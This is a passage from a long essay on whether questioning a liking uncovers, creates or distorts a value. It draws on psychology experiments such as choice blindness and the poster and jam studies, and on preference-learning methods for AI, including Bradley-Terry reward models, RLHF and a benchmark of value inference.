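The emotional and practical parts of Scheffler's account are dispositions, which can exist when nothing triggers them. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and the woman could be attached to her work long before losing her job made her notice. Scheffler also sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last, which explains why people often notice what they value when they are about to lose it.

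Scheffler applies this on a much larger scale. He asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He thinks that few people would be indifferent just because they would not be there to experience it, and that many would also find their present projects less worthwhile. This would be especially true of cancer research, because a cure may be a long way off and most of its benefits would go to people who live later. If he is right, a researcher may discover that her work matters to her partly because of people who do not yet exist, something she had never considered. Scheffler admits that his claims about these reactions are conjectures that nobody can verify.

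Real losses provide better evidence, but they can also change what a person values. A man who ignored his brother for years may start to treasure his brother's letters only after the funeral. As with Marta and the veal, evidence from before the loss would help to show whether he valued his brother then. Distress can also come from mere dependence. A smoker may be miserable without cigarettes, but if he thinks his misery is just a symptom and not a fitting response to losing something good, Scheffler's account gives no reason to say that he values smoking.

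### Earlier challenges and missing authority

Dewey could answer many of these examples by pointing to an earlier challenge. Shortly before his attack of conscience, Huck plays a cruel trick on Jim, who tells him how much it hurt, and Huck apologises. His loyalty may have grown out of that episode, much as an expert cook's instant judgment draws on years of inquiry. The woman's love of her work has probably survived some dull months and failed projects.

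Dewey could also deny that Huck's verdict against himself is a proper appraisal, because Huck applied a rule his town had taught him without asking what following it would do to Jim. This is a good defence, but Watson cannot use it so easily, because the town's principle might pass his test if Huck stated it calmly and sincerely. Lewis has an easier answer. If Huck fully imagined Jim being sold, he would probably want to help him, and want to go on wanting to.

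Those who think that a value is a desire one endorses can reply that an emotion may guide action without having any authority. Franklin-Hall makes this point about social customs that a person no longer endorses but cannot shake off emotionally. A man from a bigoted family may sincerely believe in equality and still flinch when a black neighbour sits beside him. His flinch persists despite his judgment, just as Huck's loyalty does, so if depth and persistence were enough to give an emotion authority, both would have it. Arpaly can rightly say that Jim's humanity is a reason to help him and that the neighbour's colour is no reason to flinch, but the difference would then lie in what is morally right and not in how much Huck or the man cares. Scheffler can add that the man feels his flinch to be unfitting, and so does not value keeping his distance.

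Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes a woman who has lost much of her memory and may form no new values, but still cares deeply about certain things. The history of these attachments can explain why they are values, since she could have examined them when she was well. Dewey cannot say the same of a father who loves his daughter from the hour she is born, unless any earlier trouble in his life is enough to make his love a value. An endorsement theorist can say that the father would approve of his love if asked, but he would probably approve because he already loved her.

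Neither reply covers an attachment that a person forms after losing the ability to reflect and never disowns. Franklin-Hall describes a Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and has made friends in his care home. Suppose he looks for one of them every morning and is upset when she is away. No earlier challenge tested this friendship, and he may be unable to say whether he approves of it. Dewey could decline to call it a value. But if the managers were considering moving him to another building, his attachment would still be a reason to keep him near his friend, and they would be wrong to ignore it just because he could not defend it.

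## What happens to likings when people are questioned

Marta, unlike Mr. Amato, can say what she likes and try to explain why. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how questioning people about their likings affects their answers, and the results help show whether a liking becomes a value because it is challenged.

A question might uncover a value that Marta already had, create one, or distort a liking that was sound. If her nephew's question uncovers a value, her answer should fit how she behaved before the dinner and shouldn't depend much on his wording. If the question creates a value, his wording could easily change her answer, but once she has an answer she should keep to it. If it distorts a liking, her answer should conflict with what she felt before, and she should return to her earlier liking when she stops thinking about the question. Dewey's view that appraisal improves likings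 implies that she should also end up more satisfied. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know what people felt beforehand and what they do weeks later, and few studies have measured both.

### Whether there is an answer to find

In 1980 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people facing complex, unfamiliar issues may not know what they want. Their values are then "labile", meaning that small changes in a question can change their answers. In one of their experiments, people chose between losing $50 for certain and a one-in-four chance of losing $200, and about 80% preferred the gamble. When the researchers described the $50 as the premium for insurance against the same risk, only about 35% preferred the gamble.

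Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found a more direct inconsistency among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave them 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The other gave them 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named a selling price for each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a fault in the psychologists' methods, ran their own version in 1979, and got the same result.

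In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic summed up two decades of such findings by arguing that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. A gambler who has to name a price for a bet probably starts from the prize, while one who has to choose between bets pays more attention to the odds. Neither answer is better evidence of what the gambler wanted all along.

All the gamblers would presumably rather win 79 chips than 12, so they weren't making everything up. In a 1991 paper, Fischhoff asked whether there is "anything in there" for researchers to elicit. Some researchers, he wrote, assume that people have an answer to almost any question if the interviewer words it properly, while others assume that people have only a few basic values and must work out everything else from them. Fischhoff thought people were more likely to have ready answers on familiar matters that they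 have discussed and whose consequences they have experienced. Marta has a ready answer to whether she likes beef, but probably not to how much she would pay to protect a wetland she has never seen.

Governments have wanted to know how much wetlands, groundwater and forest wildlife are worth in money. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe surveys that try to measure this. Critics complained that the questionnaires left out important information and recorded what people intended to do rather than what they did. Fischhoff and his colleagues had suggested in 1980 that interviewers should openly help people form a view, though they warned that even the greatest care might not remove every contradiction.

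On unfamiliar matters, then, the question seems to help create people's first answers more than it uncovers them. This doesn't yet show much about likings, since people can price a bet inconsistently and still know that they enjoy strawberry jam.

### Reasons for liking jam and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether people become better or worse at judging jam after thinking about why they like it. They had 49 college students taste five brands of strawberry jam that differed in quality according to trained experts. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about how they had chosen their university major. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, a book extract in The MIT Press Reader, reports that the ratings of students who wrote about their major correlated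 0.55 with those of the experts, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons.

In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Students who analysed their reasons and students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course both made choices that agreed less with expert opinion (the ratings of students who had taken the courses). Wilson and Schooler argue that giving reasons can focus people on features that sound important but have little to do with their enjoyment, and that evaluating every attribute can make the options seem more alike than they are.

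The psychologists in The MIT Press Reader give several reasons for caution about the jam result, which has become a popular argument for trusting one's gut. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining themselves, so some may have relied on the features they could still remember. In an early version, students who explained each jam right after tasting it agreed with the experts more closely, but there were only five of these students. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match their written reasons because they expected someone to check.

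A bigger problem is that the experts may not be the right standard. A student who prefers a jam that experts dislike has made no mistake by her own standard. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted this point and designed an experiment that used the students' own later satisfaction as the standard.

In one study, 43 women at the University of Virginia rated five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of which showed cats. About half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home, unobserved, from bins of rolled-up copies. Of the 21 who had given no reasons, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons.

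An experimenter who did not know which group each woman had been in telephoned the women an average of 25 days after the experiment and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a scale combining their answers, with an average of zero, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26, although both groups had liked their posters about equally when they chose them.

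The women's written reasons suggest how this happened. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 versus 0.92 per poster), while their reasons about the paintings were more evenly divided. It seems to be easier to explain what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about a Monet. The women's ratings then closely matched their reasons (average correlation 0.93). Wilson and colleagues think that the reasons faded once the poster was on the wall, and that the women went back to seeing it as they normally would.

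The distortion account predicts this, but one detail fits it less well. The women who gave reasons and still took one of the paintings were also less satisfied than the comparison group (−0.10 against 0.23). If giving reasons did harm only by leading people to the wrong poster, these women should have been as satisfied as the comparison group. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers warned against comparing women by the poster they chose. Still, giving reasons may have reduced the women's pleasure in a poster without changing their choice.

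Giving reasons seems to reduce later satisfaction less among women with more experience of art. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons scored −0.54 for later satisfaction and those who did not scored 0.21. Among women who had taken more, the scores were −0.02 and 0.14. The more experienced women's reasons about the paintings were more consistent with one another, so they were less likely to argue themselves out of a liking. This supports Dewey's account of the connoisseur, who knows which features she likes, but it suggests that a novice cannot gain that knowledge by producing reasons on demand.

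Dewey could also object that none of these women appraised anything in his sense. Ruth learned something about lactose and tried another tub of ice cream, whereas the women with the posters learned no new facts and had no time to live with any of the posters before choosing. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that people who attend to a feeling without trying to explain it do not show the same disruption. They also thought that explaining a liking does little harm when the plausible reasons are the real ones, as they probably are for a can opener.

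### Values that people hold with few reasons

People may have no better reasons for their values than for their taste in posters. In *Values*, a lecture to British psychologists, Maio (2002) notes that people use values as premises in heated debates. For example, one person opposes abortion because of the sanctity of life, while another defends it in the name of freedom. Each may feel strongly about their premise without ever having had to argue for it.

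Maio and Olson (1998) proposed in *Values as truisms* that values are cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and rarely questions. The social psychologist William McGuire had used the term in the 1960s for beliefs like "people should brush their teeth after meals." Because people rarely hear such beliefs attacked, few learn to defend them.

If values are like this, they should shift when people look for reasons and find few. In the first of three experiments, Maio and Olson asked people to analyse their reasons for their values, and their ratings of those values changed. In the second, the ratings changed only when the researchers had not given people supporting arguments beforehand. This is evidence that the ratings changed because people lacked reasons, rather than because thinking about a value is unsettling in itself. In the third, the same effect appeared across people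 who differed on a range of psychological measures.

Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) presented arguments against a value, equality, to people, who then rated it as less important. Those who had first been given some practice with the arguments resisted them more. McGuire had called this kind of preparation inoculation because exposure to a weak attack seemed to build resistance to a stronger one, as exposure to a weakened virus does.

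These experiments offer evidence both for and against the claim that a liking becomes a value only when it is challenged. If people rarely question their values, most values did not come from questioning. But being challenged did seem to make a value sturdier. An untested belief in equality can be more than talk, though Dewey might disagree, because someone can treat people as equals all her life and still be unable to tell a clever opponent why she should.

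Both lines of research need more replication. FORRT's public register of replication attempts has a page for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which lists attempts to repeat dozens of the journal's older findings. Many of those attempts failed. The jam study and the truism experiments are not listed there, so independent teams may never have strictly tested either.

### Defending an opinion one did not give

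In Sweden, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found a way to ask people for reasons behind an opinion they did not hold. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, they stopped 160 people in a park and had them fill in a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the people rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other half rated statements about current issues, including government surveillance of email and whether it is wrong to shelter immigrants whom the state has ordered to leave.

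The first page carried a lightly glued slip of paper. When the participant folded the page back, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements. A person who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now found her mark beside a statement that it should be permitted to. The experimenter asked her to read aloud and explain three of her answers, two of which had been switched.

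People corrected 47% of the switched answers, either immediately or after the experimenters hinted that something had been odd. They accepted the rest, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Scientific American reports that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The uncorrected answers had moved by 4.4 points on average, and people missed nearly a third of the switches even when they had given the most extreme answer possible.

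People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better than others at noticing the switches. Those who felt strongly about the particular statement did better, and politically active people noticed more switches on current issues than on general principles. A person's overall confidence in her moral views therefore seems a poor guide to how firmly she holds any particular one.

The participants may have trusted their own handwriting. People often misread survey questions, so someone who sees a mark she made a minute ago may reasonably assume that she meant it. Hall and his colleagues tried to make corrections easy by setting no time limit, promising not to judge anyone, and counting even vague suspicions voiced afterwards as corrections. Still, the experiment cannot completely separate trusting a written record from having no opinion.

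Experiments other than this survey have also found the effect. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first, in which people chose the more attractive of two women's faces. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, and people did not notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have reproduced this "choice blindness" in several domains, and that people can come to prefer the swapped-in option within seconds.

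Later research suggests that such a change can last when people argue for it. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 participants gave on political issues. They asked one group only to confirm the altered answers and the other to give arguments for them too. When the participants rated the issues again a week later, both groups had moved towards the false answers, but the group that had given arguments had moved considerably further. The researchers repeated the finding with 232 more people. This is the clearest evidence here that asking for reasons can create an attitude, though a week is a short time and the participants had been misled about their original answers.

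*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) reports that secretly altering people's answers in Argentina did not change how they intended to vote, although it had in earlier Swedish work. People were also less confident about the altered answers than about their real ones, even when they had not noticed the switch, so some trace of the original opinion evidently remained.

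*Rationalization is rational* argues that making up reasons after acting is often useful, though one of its examples is a man who shoots someone and then concludes that his victim must have been a threat. Instinct, custom and long practice guide people's actions alongside reasoning, and can contain information that people have never put into words. A person who invents beliefs and desires that would make sense of what she did, and then adopts them, can use that information in later decisions. Marta might notice that she always avoids veal, decide that she must care about calves, and begin to care about other animals. On this account, her explanation could be partly invented and still give her a value worth having. The process can also go wrong, as it did for the Swedish participants, who were explaining behaviour that was not their own.

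### Judgments that outlast their reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt described people who did the reverse and kept an opinion after losing their reasons for it. He and two colleagues interviewed about thirty students for a study that circulated in 2000 but never appeared in a journal. In its best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most students said that this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then admitted that they could not explain their judgment but still held it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgments usually come from intuition and the reasons come later.

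Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued that the students had reasons which the interviewer refused to count. They found that people tended not to believe the story's claim that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. Someone who doubts that claim can sensibly still think the act was wrong. Once the researchers counted these doubts and people's appeals to general moral rules, hardly anyone was left without a reason. A reader could also think that Julie and Mark took a foolish risk and were lucky, just as people blame a drunk driver who gets home safely.

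McHugh and colleagues have defended a weaker version of Haidt's claim. In interviews and surveys published in 2017, they found that some people admitted they had no reason for their judgment. In later work, they found that many people who condemned Julie and Mark because of possible harm did not apply the same principle to other risky activities. The principle may therefore have been an excuse, although most people apply even sincere principles unevenly.

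It remains unclear how many students were truly dumbfounded, but few gave up their judgment when an interviewer refuted their reasons. The women in the poster study, by contrast, changed their ratings to fit reasons they had only just thought of. These results are a problem for anyone who defines a value as a liking or dislike that survives a challenge, because the students' disapproval survived even though nothing in the interview showed that it was justified.

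Sometimes people object to the question itself. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, studied what he called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value, such as a human life, against money. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars to save a small boy or use it for the hospital's other needs. Readers thought less of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he finally saved the boy. But if he had to choose between two children who needed the same organ, they thought better of him for taking his time.

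Dewey expected a conflict between goods to start people comparing them. Tetlock's participants accepted comparing one life with another, but faulted anyone who compared a life with money. Their refusal is good evidence that they already held a value, since people don't get indignant about comparing things they merely like, such as two jams. It may also keep them from ever examining that value, even though hospitals have limited budgets and somebody has to decide what they will not pay for.

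Tetlock also found that some people relent when a trade looks less like a sale. Some of those who opposed a market in human organs softened when he asked them to suppose that it would save lives and that poor people would get help buying organs. We can't tell from their answers alone whether they were learning what their value required or had accepted a more comfortable description of the same trade.

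### Liking something because one chose it

Being asked to choose may also change a liking, even when nobody asks for reasons. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate everything again. They usually rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Brehm attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. A woman who has turned down an attractive toaster can ease that discomfort by deciding that it wasn't very good.

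For over fifty years researchers treated this as one of the safer findings in social psychology. Then Chen and Risen (2010) showed that the ratings could spread apart without any change in what people liked. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6.5 for album A and 7.5 for album B, and each rating she gives is randomly half a point too high or too low. At first she happens to rate both albums 7. The experimenter concludes that she likes them equally and asks her to choose, and she picks B because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 7.5 for B and 6.5 for A. B seems to have gained half a point and A to have lost half a point, but her liking for each has stayed the same.

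Izuma and Murayama (2013) checked the argument by simulation in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences among 80 items, added random error to their ratings, and ran the experiment 10,000 times. Ratings of chosen items still rose, and ratings of rejected items fell. The shift was larger after difficult choices than after easy ones, a pattern researchers had long regarded as a sign of dissonance.

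Chen and Risen also tested real people, who rated everything twice and only then chose, so the choice could not have caused any difference between the ratings. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, the ratings spread just as far in this order as in the usual one. Other researchers replied that the problem shrinks if people choose more or less at random between things they rate equally, and that nobody had established how random such choices are.

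A better reply was to stop the choice from reflecting any preference. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a "blind" choice arranged by Sharot and colleagues. Participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names had flashed up too briefly to read. Afterwards, the experimenters showed them which destination they had supposedly chosen, and they rated it more highly. They did not do so when a computer had made the choice. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues combined 43 experiments that avoid Chen and Risen's problem, with over 2,000 participants, and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

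So choosing something probably does make people like it somewhat more. The memory study found this change mainly for choices that people remembered making, but *When Flexibility Is Stable*, which used smells, reports that it lasted at least a week even for choices that people had forgotten. The effect of choosing makes the poster result more striking, because it should have made the women who gave reasons like their poster more, and they still ended up less happy with it.

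### Wanting without liking

All these experiments rest on the assumption that a person has one liking for a thing, which a question then uncovers or changes. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found evidence that even an unexamined liking has two separate parts, enjoying a thing and being driven to seek it out. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape at something bitter, much as human babies do, so an observer can judge how much they enjoy a taste without seeing whether they seek it out. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped eating and would have starved, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. Other rats ate greedily when their brains were electrically stimulated, but showed no more sign of enjoying the food.

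In Berridge's terms, the first rats had lost "wanting" but kept "liking". He and Terry Robinson have used the distinction to explain addiction, in which drugs may make people crave them more and more while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

Healthy people show something similar. In a 2001 experiment by Aharon and colleagues, young heterosexual men rated beautiful male and female faces as attractive, but when they could press keys to keep a face on the screen, they did so only for the women's faces. Dai, Brendl and Ariely (2010) concluded from the experiments in *Wanting, liking, and preference construction* that people can mentally represent wanting and liking separately, even in the same situation. If they are right, part of what looks like an unstable preference may be two fairly stable attitudes that different questions bring out.

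An obstacle can even make people want something more and like it less. Litt, Khan and Shiv (2010) had people try to win a prize. Those who failed were willing to pay more for it than those who won, but were more likely to trade it away once they got it. If Ruth found the shop's freezer empty, she might simply want ice cream more and enjoy it less, without making the appraisal that Dewey expected. She would then be wrong to treat her strong desire as a sign of how much she valued ice cream.

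### Tastes and moral values

The uncovering and distortion accounts explain ordinary tastes better than the creation account does. People usually like or dislike a jam before anyone asks them why, and having to explain can make their answer a less accurate guide to what they will enjoy, especially if they know little about the subject. The evidence comes from small groups of students, and only the poster study checked people's satisfaction later. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that defending a taste is enough to make it more authoritative. More experience and another taste of the jam would probably help people more than a list of reasons.

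Questions affect moral values differently. People often hold these values firmly but have few arguments for them, so they may be unable to defend a value that is still strong. Their stated views on a particular policy are easier to change, and if they argue for a view they mistakenly believe is theirs, they may keep some of it. Practice in answering objections seems to strengthen a value, but neither a false argument nor a good defence shows whether the value was right.

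None of these experiments followed people through a challenge like Marta's, in which someone she loves asks about something she has done all her life. If she changes, the people around her may not be able to judge whether the question uncovered a value or created one. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* repeated an earlier study with about 800 people and found that they were more likely to say a change revealed someone's true self when they thought the change was morally good. On the study's measure, good changes averaged 2.72, bad ones 2.14 and neutral ones 1.46. Marta's nephew would probably say she had cared about animals all along, while a cattle farmer would probably say the boy had talked her into it. They could disagree only because one of them approves of the change, even if they agree about everything she said and did.

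## What choices and ratings can show about values

Marta's nephew can talk to her, but a supermarket or a company that trains a chatbot usually has only a record of what people chose and how they rated it. Inferring what people want from such records is called preference learning. Its rules are simple enough that we can see exactly where the difference between a liking and a value is lost.

### From comparisons to a score

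People are inconsistent, so researchers who learn from choices usually assume only that the better an option is for a person, the more likely she is to pick it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is how much she expects to get out of it and β is how reliably she picks the best option. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always picking the best option.

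With only two options, and β set to 1, this becomes the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

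Suppose Marta is paid to compare chatbot answers. For each question, she sees two answers and clicks on the better one. The company then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The fitting procedure starts with arbitrary scores, uses the rule to calculate how probable they make Marta's clicks, and adjusts them to make her clicks as probable as possible. If one kind of answer beat another in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best fit scores it higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. In practice the reward model is a neural network that computes the score from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

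The company then uses the scores to train its language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) criticise the method in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* but grant that it has produced answers users prefer and reduced harmful ones.

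The first step loses Marta's reasons. She may have clicked on an answer because she enjoyed its tone, judged it to be true, or saw that the company's instructions favoured it, but the record is the same in each case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept because the same ordering of two options can stand for a tendency to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment. A click also doesn't record how strongly Marta felt, or whether she was answering for herself or for the public. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, it asked people to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that it then reduced their feedback to a single score.

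### When tone and honesty go together

Suppose the company assumes that an answer's score is

a × cheerful tone + b × honesty

where each feature counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. The company wants to learn the weights a and b. By bad luck, the cheerful answer is also the honest one in every comparison Marta sees, and its rival is a sober falsehood. The cheerful truth scores a + b and the sober falsehood scores 0. Marta picks the cheerful truth 73% of the time, so a + b must be about 1.

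Nothing in her clicks shows how to divide that 1 between the two features. Several answers fit equally well, and they disagree about what she would do if a cheerful falsehood competed with a sober truth:

| Weights (a, b) | Cheerful truth beats sober falsehood | Cheerful falsehood beats sober truth |
|---|---|---|
| All taste (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| Half and half (0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 50% |
| All value (0, 1) | 73% | 27% |
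| Loves cheer, dislikes honesty (3, −2) | 73% | 99% |

A million more comparisons of the first kind would estimate a + b very precisely but still leave this open, because the second kind depends on a − b. If the company shows Marta cheerful falsehoods beside sober truths and she picks the falsehood 40% of the time, then a − b is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. Since a + b = 1, a is about 0.3 and b is about 0.7.

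The company could also separate a from b without a conflict. Marta could choose between a cheerful truth and a sober truth, which would reveal a, and the company could subtract to get b. But this works only if the weights of the two features add together. Marta might care about tone only when she thinks two answers are equally honest. Her choices between truths would then make her look very fond of cheerfulness, and the company would wrongly expect her to accept a cheerful lie. Unless the company assumes that the weights add together, it has to see what she chooses when she can't have both cheerfulness and honesty.

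This supports part of what Dewey thought about trouble. As long as the things a person likes always come together, nobody can tell from her choices which of them she cares about, and she may not know either. But a conflict between them could reveal what she values without creating it. Weighing two parcels together gives only their total weight, while weighing them separately shows what each already weighed. To show that conflict creates values, we would need evidence that b itself went up when Marta first met a cheerful falsehood. The experiments on choosing suggest, though, that picking an option makes people like it somewhat more, so a test of this kind may slightly change what it measures.

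Also, the company, not Marta, labelled tone a taste and honesty a value. A large b shows that she will give up some cheerfulness to get the truth, but she might do that from a taste for bluntness that she has never thought about. A hospice nurse doing the same job might have a large a and be able to explain at length why a warm tone matters to frightened people. Even if the company knew the weights perfectly, it would know only how strongly each feature pulls on a person. For Perry that would be most of what there is to know, but Watson would still want to know which pull the person would stand by.

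The wrong weights do most harm once the company trains its language model on them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the score as α times what really makes an answer acceptable plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature that people happened to reward. If honesty is what really counts, cheerfulness is the spurious feature and α is 0.3, a cheerful falsehood scores 0.7 and a sober truth 0.3, so training pushes the language model towards cheerful falsehoods. In one of the paper's examples, this kind of training lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the score seemed to predict approval well in the original data.

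### Testing language models with broken pairings

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the same ambiguity to see how language models would resolve it. In their example, a patient always picks doctors who explain the options thoroughly, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants a say in her treatment, or that she likes family doctors. The two conclusions lead to different advice when she needs a specialist.

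The researchers took six values from the basic moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and not harming others, and five from Schwartz's theory. For the surface features, they had a language model propose contrasts such as formal or informal address, had people rate these for shallowness, neutrality and breadth, and kept the 20 that best met their criteria. They then wrote records of an imaginary user's choices in which one value always came with one surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that is fair. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the language model had to predict whether the user would pick an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair.

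Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta each answered 12,000 of these questions. On average they followed the value 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 did so 24% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 40%. Showing the models 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, as expected from the worked example, since more of the same evidence cannot separate two features that always go together. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they kept reasoning about the surface features.

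In the choices these models saw, formality predicted the user's behaviour exactly as well as avoiding harm did. Neither answer was wrong, and there was no real user who could say which was right. The 30% therefore measures which explanation the models favour when the evidence is balanced. This matters because real people's choices are often ambiguous in the same way, and an assistant that favours surface features will sometimes recommend a family doctor to someone who needs a surgeon.

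It is unclear whether people would do better. In one check, volunteers predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of trials, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The language models also did well when the researchers told them which value each option embodied, so their difficulty seems to be identifying those values.

The line between deep values and surface features is not always clear either. One scenario offers a choice between two tools for analysing contracts, and counts whether a tool adapts to its user or always works the same way as a surface feature. A lawyer might think consistency matters a great deal. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect pairing of value and feature is a worst case, and that they tested models only on examples in a prompt, without retraining them. All nine models are also well behind current models, so the figure may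 no longer hold.

### Wants and mistakes

The calculation of Marta's weights relied on the Bradley–Terry rule, which assumes that she tends to choose what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without any such assumption. They modeled a person as a *reward function*, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases and confusions. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts from them.

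Suppose the observer can predict perfectly what Marta will do in any situation, and knows that she orders beef every Friday. All of these explanations fit:

- She wants beef and is good at getting what she wants.
- She hates beef and reliably picks whatever she hates most.
- She wants nothing at all and runs on fixed habits.
- What she wants, in every situation, is to do exactly what she does.

Any set of wants fits any behaviour, because some possible planner would ignore those wants and produce that behaviour. More observation cannot help, since the observer in this example already knows everything Marta will do.

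Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation of the data, as scientists usually do, makes matters worse. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. The fixed-habits explanation needs little more than a description of what Marta does. A sensible explanation also has to specify what she wants, where she goes wrong and by how much, which takes a longer program. Adding two minus signs to a sensible explanation, one to the wants and one to the planner, turns it into its opposite. This makes the program hardly any longer, so comparing simplicity cannot even show whether Marta loves or hates beef.

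They proved the result about minus signs for any reasonable programming language, but admitted that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. They conjectured that sensible explanations are complicated, and supported this with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply. One might be that people do not consistently work against themselves. People evidently make such assumptions about each other, since they often agree about what someone wanted and where she made a mistake. The Bradley–Terry rule assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher score. If Marta instead tended to choose the lower score, with β at −1, weights of −0.3 and −0.7 would fit her clicks exactly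 as well as 0.3 and 0.7 do with β at 1. The company can learn from conflict cases how she trades tone against honesty only if it assumes that she is trying to get what she wants.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled people who hold false beliefs and give too much weight to immediate rewards. The model inferred each person's beliefs, biases and preferences together from their moves around a simple grid. A few moves often fitted several sets of preferences, but the model captured the range of explanations that human observers gave. It could find only the kinds of mistake its designers had included.

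Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people's mistakes come from making sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. On that assumption, a habit is a way of avoiding the effort of planning, and a choice someone thought about for longer is better evidence of what she wants. The assumption rules out the perverse Marta who always picks what she hates, but it needs care with tastes. In the poster experiment, the women who analysed their reasons were less happy with the posters they took home, so an observer who gave their choices more weight because of the extra thought would have misjudged what they liked.

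Most methods also assume that the person doesn't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed that their way of choosing stays fixed over time. Ruth's changed when she found out about lactose. An observer who averaged her choices from before and after would conclude that she was mildly fond of every sort of ice cream, which was never true.

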